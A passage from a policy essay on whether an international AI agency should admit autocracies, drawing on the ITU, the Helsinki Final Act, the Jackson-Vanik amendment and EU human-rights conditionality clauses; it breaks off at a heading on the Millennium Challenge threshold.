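The Financial Times reported in December 2019 that Chinese companies, including ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom, were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and for cameras that monitor streets and vehicles. ITU standards are voluntary, but governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt them as policy, partly because they lack the specialists to write their own. A standard that specifies which facial features a system should record can therefore influence what the police in another country buy, and it gives the companies that drafted it an advantage in selling to them.

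These cases show that a technical agency can end up making political decisions, but they are weaker evidence for admitting only democracies. The 55 governments that rejected the Dubai treaty were not bound by it, and they went on negotiating radio frequencies with the 89 that signed. If the democracies had kept China out of the ITU, Chinese companies would still have sold their cameras, and the Chinese government could have promoted the same specifications through an organisation of its own. Inside the ITU, other members can at least object to a draft, as they did when Huawei proposed "New IP", a redesigned set of internet protocols that the ITU did not adopt.

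Objecting takes time and staff, though, and companies with a product to sell have more of both than most human-rights groups. A better protection would be to exclude some subjects from the agency's mandate. An AI agency with authority over tests for dangerous capabilities does not need to publish standards for police cameras, and its founding treaty could forbid it from doing so.

### How members' politics affect an agency's design

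Critics of open membership also worry that autocratic members might keep an agency weak by refusing to give its staff independence or to accept majority votes. *Democracy, Autocracy, and the Design of International Organizations* (Tallberg and Vikberg, 2025), a working paper from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC), tested whether organisations with more democratic members have less restrictive designs.

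The paper covers 40 organisations between 1950 and 2019. Seventeen were general-purpose, such as the EU and the African Union, whose treaties let members take up almost any subject. The other 23 were task-specific, with treaties that limit them to a stated problem. The paper's examples of this second type include ICAO and the IAEA, and the classification it uses also puts the ITU in this group.

For each organisation and year, Tallberg and Vikberg averaged the members' scores on V-Dem's index of electoral democracy, which runs from 0 to 1. They compared this average with three features of the organisation's design three years later:

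- **Delegation** is the authority that members hand to bodies such as a secretariat or court, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- **Pooling** is the extent to which members decide collectively, for instance by majority vote, also from 0 to 1.
- **Access** is the opportunity for outsiders such as scientists, companies and campaign groups to take part, on a scale from 0 to 12.

The statistical model uses only changes within each organisation over time, like the within-country estimates of the EU's influence on its neighbours. It also controls for the number of members, their wealth, how much they differ in wealth and democracy, and a common trend over time.

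Across all 40 organisations, a more democratic membership was not associated with more delegation, pooling or access. In general-purpose organisations, however, a rise of 0.1 in members' average democracy score was associated with a rise of 0.05 in pooling, which Tallberg and Vikberg compare to replacing unanimity with a supermajority when members draft and approve a budget. Access rose by 0.14, roughly what an organisation would gain by letting all outside groups speak regularly at one of its five policymaking bodies. The estimate for delegation was positive but not statistically significant. In task-specific organisations, democracy had no significant relationship with any of the three features.

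A rise of 0.1 is large for a whole membership. The average in both types of organisation rose by only about 0.14 between 1975 and 2019, a period that includes the end of communist rule in Europe.

Tallberg and Vikberg attribute the difference to the risks autocrats face. If an organisation can take up any subject, an independent secretariat or a majority of members may eventually turn it towards human rights or elections. The military governments of Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced that they would leave the Economic Community of West African States, a general-purpose body, when it pressed them to hold elections. An aviation agency is unlikely to make that demand, so an autocrat can give it more authority at less risk.

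This explanation is plausible, but the study cannot establish it. Organisations do not acquire democratic members at random, so some other factor may have changed both the members and the rules. The contrast between the two types of organisation is fairly stable, remaining positive and significant in all but four of 62 alternative models. The results were most reliable for pooling and least reliable for delegation. When Tallberg and Vikberg allowed each type its own trend over time, the results for access and delegation were no longer significant. In a few models, a more democratic membership was associated with slightly less pooling in task-specific organisations.

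Tallberg and Vikberg also looked separately at task-specific organisations that deal with subjects such as defence, policing or human rights. Greater democracy did not go with more delegation, pooling or access in these organisations either, though the groups were small. This check is relevant to data-centre inspections because they could expose military secrets.

The study measures formal rules, not whether members obey them. An autocracy could accept majority voting and then hide a training run. A narrow task also does not make an organisation open to all governments. The OECD, for example, counts as task-specific but restricts its membership. Still, the findings give some reason to doubt that admitting autocracies would by itself force an AI agency to adopt weak rules, provided its treaty limits it to a stated problem.

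"Governing AI" would not be such a limit, because people use AI in policing, medicine, war and most other things that governments care about. A treaty covering only training runs above a certain size would be much closer to ICAO's. Microsoft's report similarly separates the most severe risks, on which it sees broad agreement, from making national rules compatible and widening access to the technology. But a narrow treaty can go out of date. If developers found a way to build dangerous models with less computing power, the agency would need a wider mandate, and the Chinese government would have to decide whether it still trusted the other members not to widen it further.

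## Security and human rights in one agreement: the Helsinki Final Act

The EU requires a country to be democratic before it joins, while ICAO does not. The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE) admitted both democracies and dictatorships, and all of them promised to respect human rights in the same document that dealt with borders and military exercises. The leaders of 35 states, including the United States, Canada and the Soviet Union, signed this document, the Helsinki Final Act, on 1 August 1975. An AI agreement on the same model would admit China without a political test but require it to make promises about human rights when it joined.

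### The bargain

The Soviet Union wanted the West to accept eastern Europe's postwar borders and had been proposing a European security conference since 1954. In Principle III of the CSCE's *Final Act* (1975), the signatories regard one another's frontiers as "inviolable". Western negotiators secured a sentence elsewhere in the Act that allows states to change frontiers peacefully and by agreement, which kept German reunification possible.

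In return, the West asked for commitments on human rights. Principle VII covers freedom of thought, conscience and religion, and confirms "the right of the individual to know and act upon his rights". The last of the document's three main parts, known as baskets, deals with human contacts and information. In it, governments made modest, practical promises to "favourably consider" requests to visit relatives abroad, lower the fees for exit papers where necessary, put more foreign newspapers on sale and give resident foreign journalists multiple-entry visas.

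The Soviet side had protections too. Principle I recognises every state's right to choose its own political system, and Principle VI forbids intervention in internal affairs. All ten principles carry equal weight, so if a Western diplomat cited Principle VII on behalf of a jailed writer, a Soviet diplomat could answer with Principle VI. Badalassi and Snyder recount in *The CSCE and the End of the Cold War* that the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had promised a "strong 'no'" to anyone who raised such issues in order to weaken the Soviet social order.

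The Final Act was not legally binding. The signatories declared it ineligible for registration under Article 102 of the UN Charter, which covers the registration of treaties. Western governments did not want a treaty that gave Soviet borders full legal recognition, and the Soviet government did not want to face a court over its prisoners. Participating states call the commitments "politically binding" (Bond, 2025, *The Helsinki Final Act at 50*). No court can order a government to comply with them, but a government that breaks them can expect criticism and perhaps worse relations with other states.

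Respect for human rights was never a condition of admission. The Final Act's principles apply to all participants "irrespective of their political, economic or social systems", and no government had to release a prisoner before it signed. Spain took part while Franco was still in power. Albania and Andorra were the only European countries to stay out.

Many people in the West thought the Soviet Union had got the better deal. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, said the Soviets could write the third basket "in Swahili" for all the difference it would make (Pap 2025, *Deal-makers, Human Rights Activists, and the Everyday Politics of the Helsinki Process*). The Wall Street Journal urged President Gerald Ford not to go to Helsinki.

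### Publication, monitoring and arrests

The closing paragraphs of the Final Act require every government to publish the text and make it known "as widely as possible". Soviet newspapers printed it in full. Soviet citizens who wanted to leave the country, or to worship or write freely, could quote a promise their leader had signed.

On 12 May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov founded a group in Moscow to monitor whether the Soviet government was complying with the Final Act. Its members collected reports of violations and sent them to the other governments that had signed. In November the KGB's *About the Hostile Actions of the So-called Group for Assistance of Implementation* (1976) informed the party leadership that the group meant to cast doubt on Soviet sincerity, mainly over the third basket. Orlov had also pressed an American diplomat to have the group's material used at the first review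 conference, in Belgrade the next year. The memo is hostile, but it shows the security police understood that the activists, who had no power over their own government, were supplying evidence to governments that had some.

Similar groups formed in Ukraine and Lithuania. In Prague, writers and former politicians launched Charter 77 in January 1977, calling on the Czechoslovak government to honour the Final Act and the UN human-rights covenants it had ratified.

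The Soviet leadership had already decided to keep jailing its critics. In December 1975, according to the National Security Archive's *Moscow Helsinki Group 40th Anniversary* (2016), KGB chief Yuri Andropov told the Politburo that the country held 860 political prisoners. The police had also given "prophylactic treatment", usually a warning, to 63,108 people between 1971 and 1974. Andropov concluded that the arrests would have to continue despite foreign attention. In January 1977, Andropov and Rudenko's *How to halt Helsinki Groups* proposed measures against leading members in Moscow, Ukraine and Lithuania. Police arrested Orlov the following month. In 1978 a court sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp and five in exile. The Moscow group shut down in 1982, and in 1985 the CIA judged that the Soviet authorities had "effectively repressed" open human-rights activity.

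The Final Act made life more dangerous during its first decade for the people who relied on it most. It gave them a text to quote and an audience abroad, but did not protect them from arrest.

### The review conferences

The Final Act set a date for governments to meet again and discuss how well they had carried it out. At that meeting, held in Belgrade from October 1977 to March 1978, American delegates began to raise individual human rights cases openly, which earlier diplomats had done in private. Soviet delegates called this interference, and the meeting ended with a short statement that did not mention human rights. The next conference, in Madrid, lasted from 1980 to 1983 because of quarrels over the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and martial law in Poland. It still produced new commitments on religion and trade unions, and an agreement to hold separate talks in Stockholm on military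 confidence-building.

The West had more to bargain with at the Vienna conference, which opened in November 1986, because Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader since 1985, wanted negotiations to reduce conventional forces in Europe. Western delegations withheld their agreement until they saw progress on human rights. The final document, adopted in January 1989, let any participating state demand information about a human-rights case in another, which then had to reply and hold a meeting on request. Pap notes that individuals and campaign groups never gained the right to submit complaints, so a prisoner still needed a foreign government to raise the case.

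In October 1991, less than three months before the Soviet Union ceased to exist, all the participants at a meeting in Moscow declared that their human-rights commitments were "matters of direct and legitimate concern to all participating states". The Soviet government thus gave up the reading of Principle VI it had relied on since 1975.

### Military inspection at Stockholm

The Final Act's military provisions were weak at first. Governments were to announce exercises of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. They could invite foreign observers if they wished, and the text describes the whole arrangement as voluntary.

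The Stockholm conference opened in January 1984 to negotiate something stronger. The NATO countries wanted specific measures, while the Soviet Union and its allies preferred general declarations, and they argued over this for most of the first 18 months. Soviet negotiators did not signal that they would accept on-site inspection until late summer 1986. That September the participants adopted the CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament* (1986).

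Under the new rules, a government had to give 42 days' notice of major exercises and exchange a calendar of them every year. Another state that suspected an unannounced exercise could demand an inspection. The host could not refuse, though no state had to accept more than three inspections a year. The inspectors had to be in the country within 36 hours of the request and had 48 hours to look around. American officers carried out the first inspection in August 1987, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk. *Accord at Stockholm*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, calls the document the first arms-control agreement since 1979.

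The Stockholm rules, like the Final Act, were only politically binding, and the Soviet Union accepted inspectors while it was still a one-party state. This supports those who want only technical conditions for membership in an AI agency. Soviet diplomats also negotiated rights language and inspections within the same process, which suggests that rights language does not necessarily drive an authoritarian government away from inspections. But the inspectors were looking for tanks and large troop formations, which are much harder to hide than a training run.

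### How much did Helsinki contribute to the end of communist rule?

Thomas (2001), in *The Helsinki Effect*, argues that the Final Act's human-rights norms contributed directly to the fall of communist governments by changing what East and West talked about and giving opposition movements a common platform. Snyder, in *Human Rights Activism and the End of the Cold War*, emphasizes the network of activists in the East and their supporters in the West more than the norms. This network made human rights a regular subject of diplomacy, and governments on both sides changed their policies in response. Badalassi and Snyder acknowledge dissenters but find that many historians credit the Helsinki process with some part in the outcome.

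The timing is a problem for this view, because the same text was in force from 1975 to 1985, and by 1982 the police had crushed organised dissent across most of the Soviet bloc. Bond thinks the Final Act played a key role in ending the Cold War, but describes the review meetings of that decade as unproductive and writes that communist governments took their commitments seriously only under Gorbachev. Sceptics therefore credit Gorbachev and the failing economy he inherited. The price of oil, a leading Soviet export, roughly halved in 1986. In 1989 Gorbachev declined to send troops to save the governments of eastern Europe, although earlier Soviet leaders had sent them into Hungary and Czechoslovakia. Albania also counts against Thomas's view, because it had refused to sign and its communists still lost power by 1992, although the revolutions in neighbouring countries surely contributed.

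Research in the archives of the eastern security services suggests how the two explanations fit together. According to Pap, the historian Douglas Selvage found that the police could destroy the monitoring groups at home but not the groups' network abroad. Communist governments needed Western loans, trade and arms agreements, and Western campaigners asked about prisoners whenever these were discussed. Another historian, Oliver Bange, argues that Gorbachev's government made concessions on human rights in exchange for military security. Officers of the Stasi, the East German secret police, saw this as a sell-out.

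Although Helsinki probably didn't cause the Soviet Union's economic trouble or bring Gorbachev to power, it probably mattered later, when a Soviet leader needed something from the West and Western governments could point to an agreed list of promises, with names attached. Orlov's release followed this pattern. The Soviet government sent him to the United States in 1986 as part of a deal that also settled a spy scandal before a summit. On this account, a rights promise can have an effect years after it is signed, but only if the government that made it comes to need its critics' cooperation.

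The gains in Russia did not last. Bond reports that Vladimir Putin rejected the 1991 declaration and that Russia has refused military inspections in recent years. A Moscow court ordered the dissolution of the Moscow Helsinki Group in January 2023. The Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which succeeded the CSCE, takes nearly all decisions by consensus and cannot compel a member to comply.

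### Trade in return for emigration

Congress tried a more direct method in the same year as the Final Act. In August 1972 the Soviet government had begun charging educated emigrants a fee, which could reach tens of thousands of dollars and fell mostly on Jews who wanted to leave for Israel. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik responded by amending a trade bill that became law in January 1975. Their amendment denied normal tariffs and government credits to communist countries that restricted emigration, though the president could waive the rule each year. Making a benefit depend on a state's political conduct in this way is called conditionality. The amendment's preamble mentions fundamental human rights, but Pregelj (2005) points out in *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment* that the operative terms concern only emigration.

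| Year | Jews leaving the Soviet Union | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | about 1,000 | |
| 1973 | about 34,800 | Congress debates the amendment |
| 1975 | about 13,200 | The amendment becomes law |
| 1977 | 16,736 | |
| 1979 | 51,320 | The superpowers sign the SALT II arms treaty |
| 1980 | under 22,000 | Relations collapse after the invasion of Afghanistan |
| 1984 | under 1,000 | |
| 1990 | 213,042 | Gorbachev seeks American trade |

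Published counts differ somewhat. The figures for 1977 to 1980 come from JTA's *Ups and Downs of Jewish Emigration Linked to U.S.-Soviet Relations*, the 1984 figure from the Helsinki Commission's *Religious Persecution in USSR* (1985), and the 1990 figure from the encyclopedia entry *Jackson-Vanik Agreement*.

Emigration was higher while Congress was debating the amendment than in the first years after it passed. The threat had some effect, since Soviet officials had stopped collecting the fee by the spring of 1973. But another amendment capped American credits at $300 million, when Soviet leaders had hoped for as much as $40 billion. Freedman (1982), in *Soviet Jewry and Soviet Foreign Policy*, thinks they had been willing to accept Jackson's condition as long as the credits were large. Once large credits were no longer available, they repudiated the trade agreement. The size of the reward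 mattered, as it did with the EU's offers to its neighbours.

The amendment explains the later peaks less well. Its supporters, according to JTA, credit it with the release of many tens of thousands of Jews. Freedman attributes the emigration of the 1970s to a wider set of Soviet concerns, including grain, technology, arms treaties and fear of an American alliance with China. The emigration of ethnic Germans from the Soviet Union supports this broader explanation. It rose from 341 in 1970 to 9,791 in 1976 and stayed above 7,000 a year through 1979, while Soviet trade with West Germany grew nearly eightfold over the decade. The amendment was not aimed at West German trade, and Freedman attributes the rise in emigration to the emigrants' own campaign and to what the Soviet leadership wanted from the West German government.

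### Arms control without rights terms

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced agreements on nuclear weapons in 1972 and 1979, neither of which covered human rights. On 8 February 1977 President Jimmy Carter said that human rights could "legitimately be severed" from work on arms reduction. Soviet police arrested Orlov two days later, and Pravda, the party newspaper, rejected the idea that Carter could criticise Soviet conduct at home and still expect progress on missiles.

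Human rights affected the politics of the second SALT agreement, although its text left them out. The agreement needed approval by the US Senate, where support for Soviet Jews was strong, so the Soviet government had a reason to let more of them leave. Their emigration peaked for the decade in the year the agreement was signed. The incentive disappeared when Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote after the invasion of Afghanistan. Both governments still broadly observed the treaty's limits for several years without ratifying it. They could count missile launchers by satellite, so neither had to rely on the other's courts or newspapers to check compliance.

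### A Helsinki-style agreement on AI

An AI agreement built on the Final Act would be open to any government willing to sign. Its security section could begin with invitations to foreign observers and advance notice of training runs above a certain size, similar to the notice the Final Act called for before large military exercises. A second section could cover trade in chips and joint work by safety researchers. The third would contain promises on rights, such as limits on AI-assisted surveillance, visas for foreign journalists, and protection for engineers who report a dangerous model. Protecting engineers would also support the security section, since insiders sometimes reveal problems that inspectors miss.

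Each government would have to publish the text at home and attend regular review meetings, where other governments could ask about named individuals. It would not have to change anything before joining. Pressure to do so would come afterwards, from citizens who quoted the text and from foreign governments that wanted an answer before approving the next shipment of chips.

An AI body would have to move much faster. Eleven years passed between the voluntary notices of 1975 and the compulsory inspections of 1986, but Chinese AI developers trail American ones by months. The founders would probably need to include inspections in the first agreement, before they had time to build trust through smaller steps.

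China would also have good reasons to refuse. The rights promises that Soviet leaders accepted in 1975 seemed to carry almost no risk, and 16 years later their state was gone. Even a Chinese leader who doubted that Helsinki caused the collapse might think the risk not worth taking. The better the evidence advocates of a rights section offer that the Final Act weakened communist rule, the more reason they give Beijing to stay out. The Chinese government has already faced similar pressure at home. In 2008 a group of Chinese intellectuals published Charter 08, modelled on the Czechoslovak charter, and a court later sentenced Liu Xiaobo, who helped write it, to 11 years in prison.

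A non-interference clause might not reassure Beijing, since Principle VI did not stop Western governments from raising individual cases. Chinese negotiators also know how American conditions can expand. After the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, members of Congress tried repeatedly to end China's waiver under Jackson-Vanik. Pregelj records that their reasons included religious freedom, the trade deficit and weapons sales, although the law was about emigration. All the attempts failed, but China did not get permanent normal trade status until 2002.

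The Soviet Union also wanted recognition of borders, which only the West could give. This has no obvious equivalent in AI. The closest may be an end to restrictions on advanced chips, but democracies would be reluctant to offer that. Without a large reward, China might make the same calculation as Albania, whose leaders, according to research that Pap describes, recognised that stability at home required isolation.

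China might still sign if the rights section were vague enough. Soviet leaders suppressed the monitoring groups within six years, and a government with AI surveillance could probably do it faster. Founders could instead put the rights promises in a separate document, so that China could decline it and still accept inspections. At Helsinki, however, a government that wanted the principle on frontiers also had to sign the one on human rights. Western governments would have had much less to bargain with if it could have signed the first alone.

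## Human-rights clauses and the charge of selectivity: EU agreements with developing countries

Unlike the Helsinki Final Act, which set no penalty for governments that broke their human-rights promises, the European Union's agreements with developing countries allow it to cut aid to a government that abuses its citizens or rigs an election. Critics say the EU punishes weak governments and spares useful ones. An AI agency that kept checking its members' human-rights records after admitting them could face the same complaint.

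### How the clause works

The idea goes back to 1977, when the European Community suspended aid to Uganda during Idi Amin's rule. According to Moberg's *The Condition of Conditionality*, that case shaped the clause that the EU added to its agreement with African, Caribbean and Pacific (ACP) states in 1996. The *Cotonou Agreement* replaced that agreement in 2000 and eventually covered 79 ACP states. It kept the clause in two parts. Article 9 calls human rights, democratic principles and the rule of law "essential elements". Under general treaty law, a party may suspend a treaty if another party seriously breaches an essential provision, so the label gives the EU legal grounds to stop cooperating.

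Article 96 sets out what happens next. In its revised form it has three stages:

1. The two sides try to settle the matter through political dialogue, unless the case is urgent.
2. If that fails, one side invites the other to formal consultations, which must begin within 30 days and end within 120.
3. If they find no acceptable solution, or the accused government refuses to talk, the other side may take "appropriate measures". These must be proportional and disrupt the agreement as little as possible. Suspension is a last resort.

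Either side can invoke the clause, so in principle Barbados could call the EU to consultations, though it has no aid to withhold. When the EU invokes it, the Commission proposes consultations and the member governments decide. A qualified majority is enough to open them, but Del Biondo (2011), in *EU Aid Conditionality in ACP Countries*, notes that in practice the governments act by consensus. A few reluctant governments can therefore keep a case from starting.

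A suspension of aid also stops less aid than the name suggests. Portela (2007), in *Aid Suspensions as Coercive Tools?*, explains that it mainly stops new projects and money that the recipient government would have managed itself. Humanitarian aid and projects already under way continue, and member states may keep giving their own aid. This partly answers a worry in ECDPM's *Cotonou Article 96*, a discussion paper written from the ACP side, that using the clause could damage the agreement's main aim of ending poverty.

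Neither article defines how serious an abuse must be to count as a breach. The Commission wrote a long explanation of the essential elements in 1998, but Moberg found that neither the Commission nor the member governments ever referred to it when they used the clause.

The Samoa Agreement, Cotonou's successor, began to apply provisionally on 1 January 2024. Article 9 keeps the human-rights and democracy commitments, and Article 101 contains a procedure for disputes. As under Cotonou, only officials take part in the talks, which Saltnes, in *The EU's human rights policy is deficient*, considers the policy's real fault. Companies can complain to the Commission when a foreign government violates trade rules, but people whose rights a government has violated have no equivalent way to start a case.

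### When the EU has used it

Moberg lists every time the EU opened consultations between 1996 and 2014. There were 23 cases in 13 countries.

| Main reason | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A coup or other undemocratic change of government | 14 | Fiji 2000, Mauritania 2005 and 2008 |
| A flawed election or similar failing | 6 | Togo 1998, Haiti 2000 |
| Human-rights violations | 3 | Liberia 2001 and 2003, Zimbabwe 2001 |

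The clause is usually called a human-rights clause, but the EU has mostly used it to defend elected government. A coup is public and happens on a particular day, whereas torture may go on for years unseen by diplomats. Portela points out that the government responsible for torture can dispute the evidence, which gives its friends in the EU a reason to withhold consent.

To test for double standards, Moberg compared the EU's list with the work of the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights. The committee had sent formal lists of questions to 41 ACP states, and the EU had called only five of those states to consultations. The mismatch, which Moberg calls striking, is weak evidence of double standards, because the committee sends such questions to most governments that have joined the treaty, including those of Barbados and Mauritius, and sending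 them does not mean it has found abuse.

Researchers disagree about whether the EU has treated even coups consistently. Del Biondo, relying on an earlier evaluation, reports that sanctions followed every clear-cut coup in the ACP countries. Moberg cites a later count by Saltnes, who found six coups after which the EU did not invoke the clause. The two counts cover different years and may define a coup differently. The EU can also cut aid without using Article 96. *Aid sanctions and political conditionality* (Crawford and Kacarska, 2017) describes how it did so in Mali in 2012, immediately after soldiers overthrew the elected president.

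The contrasts are sharper where a president or ruling party kept power by dishonest means or by force.

| What happened | EU opened consultations | EU did not |
|---|---|---|
| A referendum let a president run again | Guinea, after a vote in 2001 | Chad, after a vote in 2005 |
| A seriously flawed national election | Togo, 1998 | Nigeria, 2007 |
| Political violence and arrests | Zimbabwe, 2001 | Ethiopia, 2005 |

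In Nigeria, EU observers reported fraud so serious that nobody could have confidence in the results, and their leader called the vote one of the worst the EU had ever observed. When EU and Nigerian ministers met a year later, they hardly discussed democracy. In Ethiopia, more than 200 people died in protests after the 2005 election, and the authorities arrested tens of thousands. The EU and other donors stopped paying money directly into the government's budget that December, but they resumed support through a new programme about a year later.

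No pair of cases matches exactly. Guinea had also held an undemocratic parliamentary election by the time the EU acted, and Zimbabwe's government was undermining the courts as well as tolerating violence. Still, these differences in conduct are hardly large enough to explain why the EU treated the countries differently.

Del Biondo studied five countries that escaped consultations after flawed elections: Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Chad. Security interests best explained why the EU had not opened consultations. Ethiopian troops had fought Islamist forces in Somalia, Kenya had agreed to put suspected Somali pirates on trial, and Nigeria had supplied most of the peacekeepers in Liberia and Sierra Leone. Trade mattered only for Nigeria, which sold oil to Europe. In Chad, France had a military base and openly supported the president's plan to run again. Ethiopia and Rwanda were also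 reducing poverty quickly, so cutting aid might have hurt people it was visibly helping.

These explanations are plausible, but Del Biondo chose countries that the EU had spared and then looked for EU interests there, a method that will nearly always find some. In *The European Union's Human Rights Policy*, Saltnes makes this criticism of the research generally, and reports that the clause also went unused in countries where the EU had no special interest. Crawford and Kacarska cite a study by Hazelzet that found almost the opposite of what Del Biondo did. In that study, suspension was more likely when the abuses were more severe, whatever the EU's economic or strategic interests.

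The evidence of double standards is stronger outside the ACP group. According to Moberg, by 2014 the EU had the right to call more than 140 states to consultations under such clauses, but had done so only with ACP states, most of them poor and dependent on aid. Crawford and Kacarska found that the EU had never invoked the clauses in its agreements with North Africa and the Middle East, although most governments there were autocratic. European governments feared uncontrolled migration and interruptions to energy supplies. In 2008 the EU opened negotiations with Muammar Gaddafi's Libya on an agreement that excluded democracy and human-rights projects from the start.

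The EU is thus most likely to act after a coup in a poor country that depends on European aid, and somewhat less likely to act against a strategically important government. But it usually takes no action, whatever the abuse, even in countries that matter little to Europe.

### Sovereign equality

Governments in the Global South object first on grounds of sovereign equality, because under these agreements the side that pays also judges the other, which has to explain itself. *From Political to Migration-Based Conditionality in EU Development Policy* describes conditionality in general as a way for a more powerful party to constrain the choices of a less powerful one.

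The usual reply is that these governments signed the agreement and no country is entitled to another's money. Most had also accepted the same standards under the UN's covenant on civil and political rights, which bound 63 of the 79 ACP states in 2014, by Moberg's count.

This reply is partly right, but some governments can refuse more easily than others. Australia turned down a human-rights clause in 1997, and it and the EU settled for a political declaration instead of a treaty. Poorer countries have more to lose by refusing. When the Samoa Agreement opened for signature in November 2023, only 44 of the 79 states were ready to sign, as Chadwick (2023) reported in *Holdouts overshadow EU's new partnership with Africa, Caribbean, Pacific*. The others, including Nigeria, Rwanda and Senegal, risked losing access to European Investment Bank loans if they did not sign by the end of the year. Uganda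 attached a declaration, recorded in the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank, that it would recognise measures taken under the agreement before its own ratification only if they were consistent with its constitution and laws.

Consent would justify an AI agency's conditions on access to its own models and computing power. It would do less to justify penalties on outsiders, such as a ban on selling chips to any country that failed the agency's political test, because those countries would not have consented.

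### Double standards

The second objection is that outsiders may judge, but the EU does so dishonestly. Saltnes offers the best defence of the EU. In 2014 Uganda adopted a harsh law against gay people, and the United States, Norway, the Netherlands and Denmark suspended aid. The EU kept paying and gave more support to Ugandan civil society, because it feared the government might retaliate by closing health services that gay people used. On this view, similar abuses can call for different responses, and the EU should have to justify the difference instead of treating every case alike.

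That is a reasonable account of Uganda, where the penalty could have hurt the people the EU wanted to protect. It is less convincing for Nigeria in 2007. Consultations do not in themselves cut aid, and it is hard to see how an invitation to discuss a stolen election would have harmed Nigerian voters. A government that says its principles conflicted should at least state publicly which ones it weighed, so that others can judge whether the conflict was real.

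### The colonial precedent

In the nineteenth century, European governments treated only "civilised" states as full members of the international legal order. To qualify, a state needed laws and courts that Europeans considered adequate. Until it had them, European consuls could try their own citizens on its territory. Japan rewrote its legal codes on European models and ended the consular courts in 1899. Britain and the United States kept theirs in China until 1943. The governments that set this "standard of civilisation" also ruled colonies whose inhabitants had no say in how they were governed.

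Critics see a democracy test as a new version of the old standard, with many of the same countries as judges. The EU's agreements with ACP states do have colonial origins, since they grew out of a section on overseas territories that France put into the 1957 Treaty of Rome. In a 2021 book, Saltnes warns that human-rights sanctions may come across as "neo-colonially intrusive".

But African governments have their own democratic rule, through the African Union (AU), against unconstitutional changes of government. *A Strong Norm for Democratic Governance in Africa* (Leininger, 2014) found that the AU had intervened in most such cases after 2004. It suspended Mali after the 2012 coup, and between 2021 and 2023 it suspended Mali again, along with Guinea, Sudan, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon. African states had also campaigned for decades to exclude apartheid South Africa from UN agencies. It is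 therefore hard to argue that penalising a country for its form of government is a purely European idea.

The AU has been inconsistent, however. It did not suspend Chad in 2021, when army officers installed the late president's son. It has also been much slower to punish presidents who rewrite constitutions to stay in office than to punish coups. Sitting presidents adopted the rule against coups, which serves their interests.

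Public opinion gives the colonial objection limited support. Afrobarometer, an African survey network, interviewed people in 39 countries between 2021 and 2023. About two-thirds preferred democracy to any other kind of government, but roughly half would accept a military takeover if elected leaders abused their power. The survey undermines the claim that support for democracy is foreign to Africa, though people who want free elections may not want the EU to enforce them.

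Rights groups in developing countries have often asked for outside pressure. Black South African leaders called for sanctions on their own country, and Del Biondo notes that Nigerian civil society pressed for a tough line against the military government of the 1990s. But in 2011 dozens of African organisations opposed a British threat to cut aid over the treatment of gay people, partly because they expected a backlash against the people it was meant to help. The disagreement was over tactics, and it is a good reason to consult local groups before imposing a penalty.

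### Rules written by others

ACP governments complained in the 1990s that the EU claimed the final word on what the essential elements meant. Membership figures support a similar complaint about AI. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the September 2024 final report of an expert body appointed by the UN Secretary-General, examined seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN. It found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, were party to none of them, while seven were party to all.

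The figure of 118 countries refers only to absence from these seven initiatives, though they include several of the most influential texts. One of the seven was a statement by G7 ministers, which only G7 members could join, so no other country could have taken part in all of them. The count also leaves out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions, in which the poorer countries did take part, and it predates the founding of WAICO in July 2026.

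One remedy is to write the rules at the UN. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) propose a UN-centred system that gives developing countries more representation. They wrote the report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference and also criticise export controls in it, so the proposal suits China as well as the countries that have been left out.

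Founders of an AI body could also answer the charge of selectivity by borrowing rules that southern governments helped to write. Newly independent states took part in the final negotiations on the UN covenant on civil and political rights, which the General Assembly adopted in 1966 and which protects privacy. A surveillance condition based on that text would be harder to dismiss as a western invention. It would not bring in China, because China signed the covenant in 1998 but had still not ratified it a quarter of a century later. But it could make the condition more acceptable to governments such as Kenya's and Brazil's, which might otherwise see it as a tool in other countries' rivalry.

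### Does selective use discredit the conditions?

A government that breaks a fair rule is still at fault even if others break it and go unpunished. The EU later overlooked fraud in Nigeria, but that does not excuse the 2000 coup in Fiji. To that extent, selective use of human-rights conditions is a reason to criticise the EU rather than the conditions themselves.

But unequal enforcement also changes what governments learn from the rule. A president who watched the EU deal with Guinea and Ethiopia could reasonably conclude that sending troops to fight Islamists offers better protection than holding an honest election. If the exemptions follow a pattern, the clause rewards governments for being strategically useful, and rulers can adapt to that as easily as to the written standard.

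Better administration might reduce the problem, but probably only for some conditions. ECDPM's *Political conditionality in the EU's development cooperation* reports that the EU and its members have found it very hard to agree on cut-off points for aid, partly because each government answers to its own public opinion and interest groups. They have been most consistent about coups, where the facts are rarely in doubt. Mass surveillance is much more like torture, because it grows gradually and in secret, and the government responsible can call it ordinary policing. An AI agency that made limits on surveillance a continuing duty would therefore probably enforce them rarely, unless it published thresholds in advance and let an independent panel open cases. Allowing people under surveillance to complain to that panel, as companies can in trade disputes, would make it harder for governments to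 ignore a case.

The EU could spare Nigeria by doing nothing, but an agency with an entry test would have to give every applicant an answer. It would still face pressure to make exceptions when deciding whom to admit, especially for China, whose participation matters most to safety. If the founders admitted China anyway and applied the test strictly to everyone else, they would mainly exclude poor countries with no frontier developers, which have little to do with the danger and could use the help.

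## Choosing countries by democracy scores: two American programmes

An AI agency could make such exceptions harder by publishing a numerical pass mark before anyone applied. Several organisations already grade the political system of nearly every country each year, so the founders would only need to choose an index and a cut-off. The United States has selected countries both with and without a published rule. The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), a government aid agency, tests applicants against published thresholds, and for more than a decade it based one of them on Freedom House scores. President Joe Biden invited about 110 governments to his Summit for Democracy in 2021 without publishing a rule.

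### The Millennium Challenge threshold

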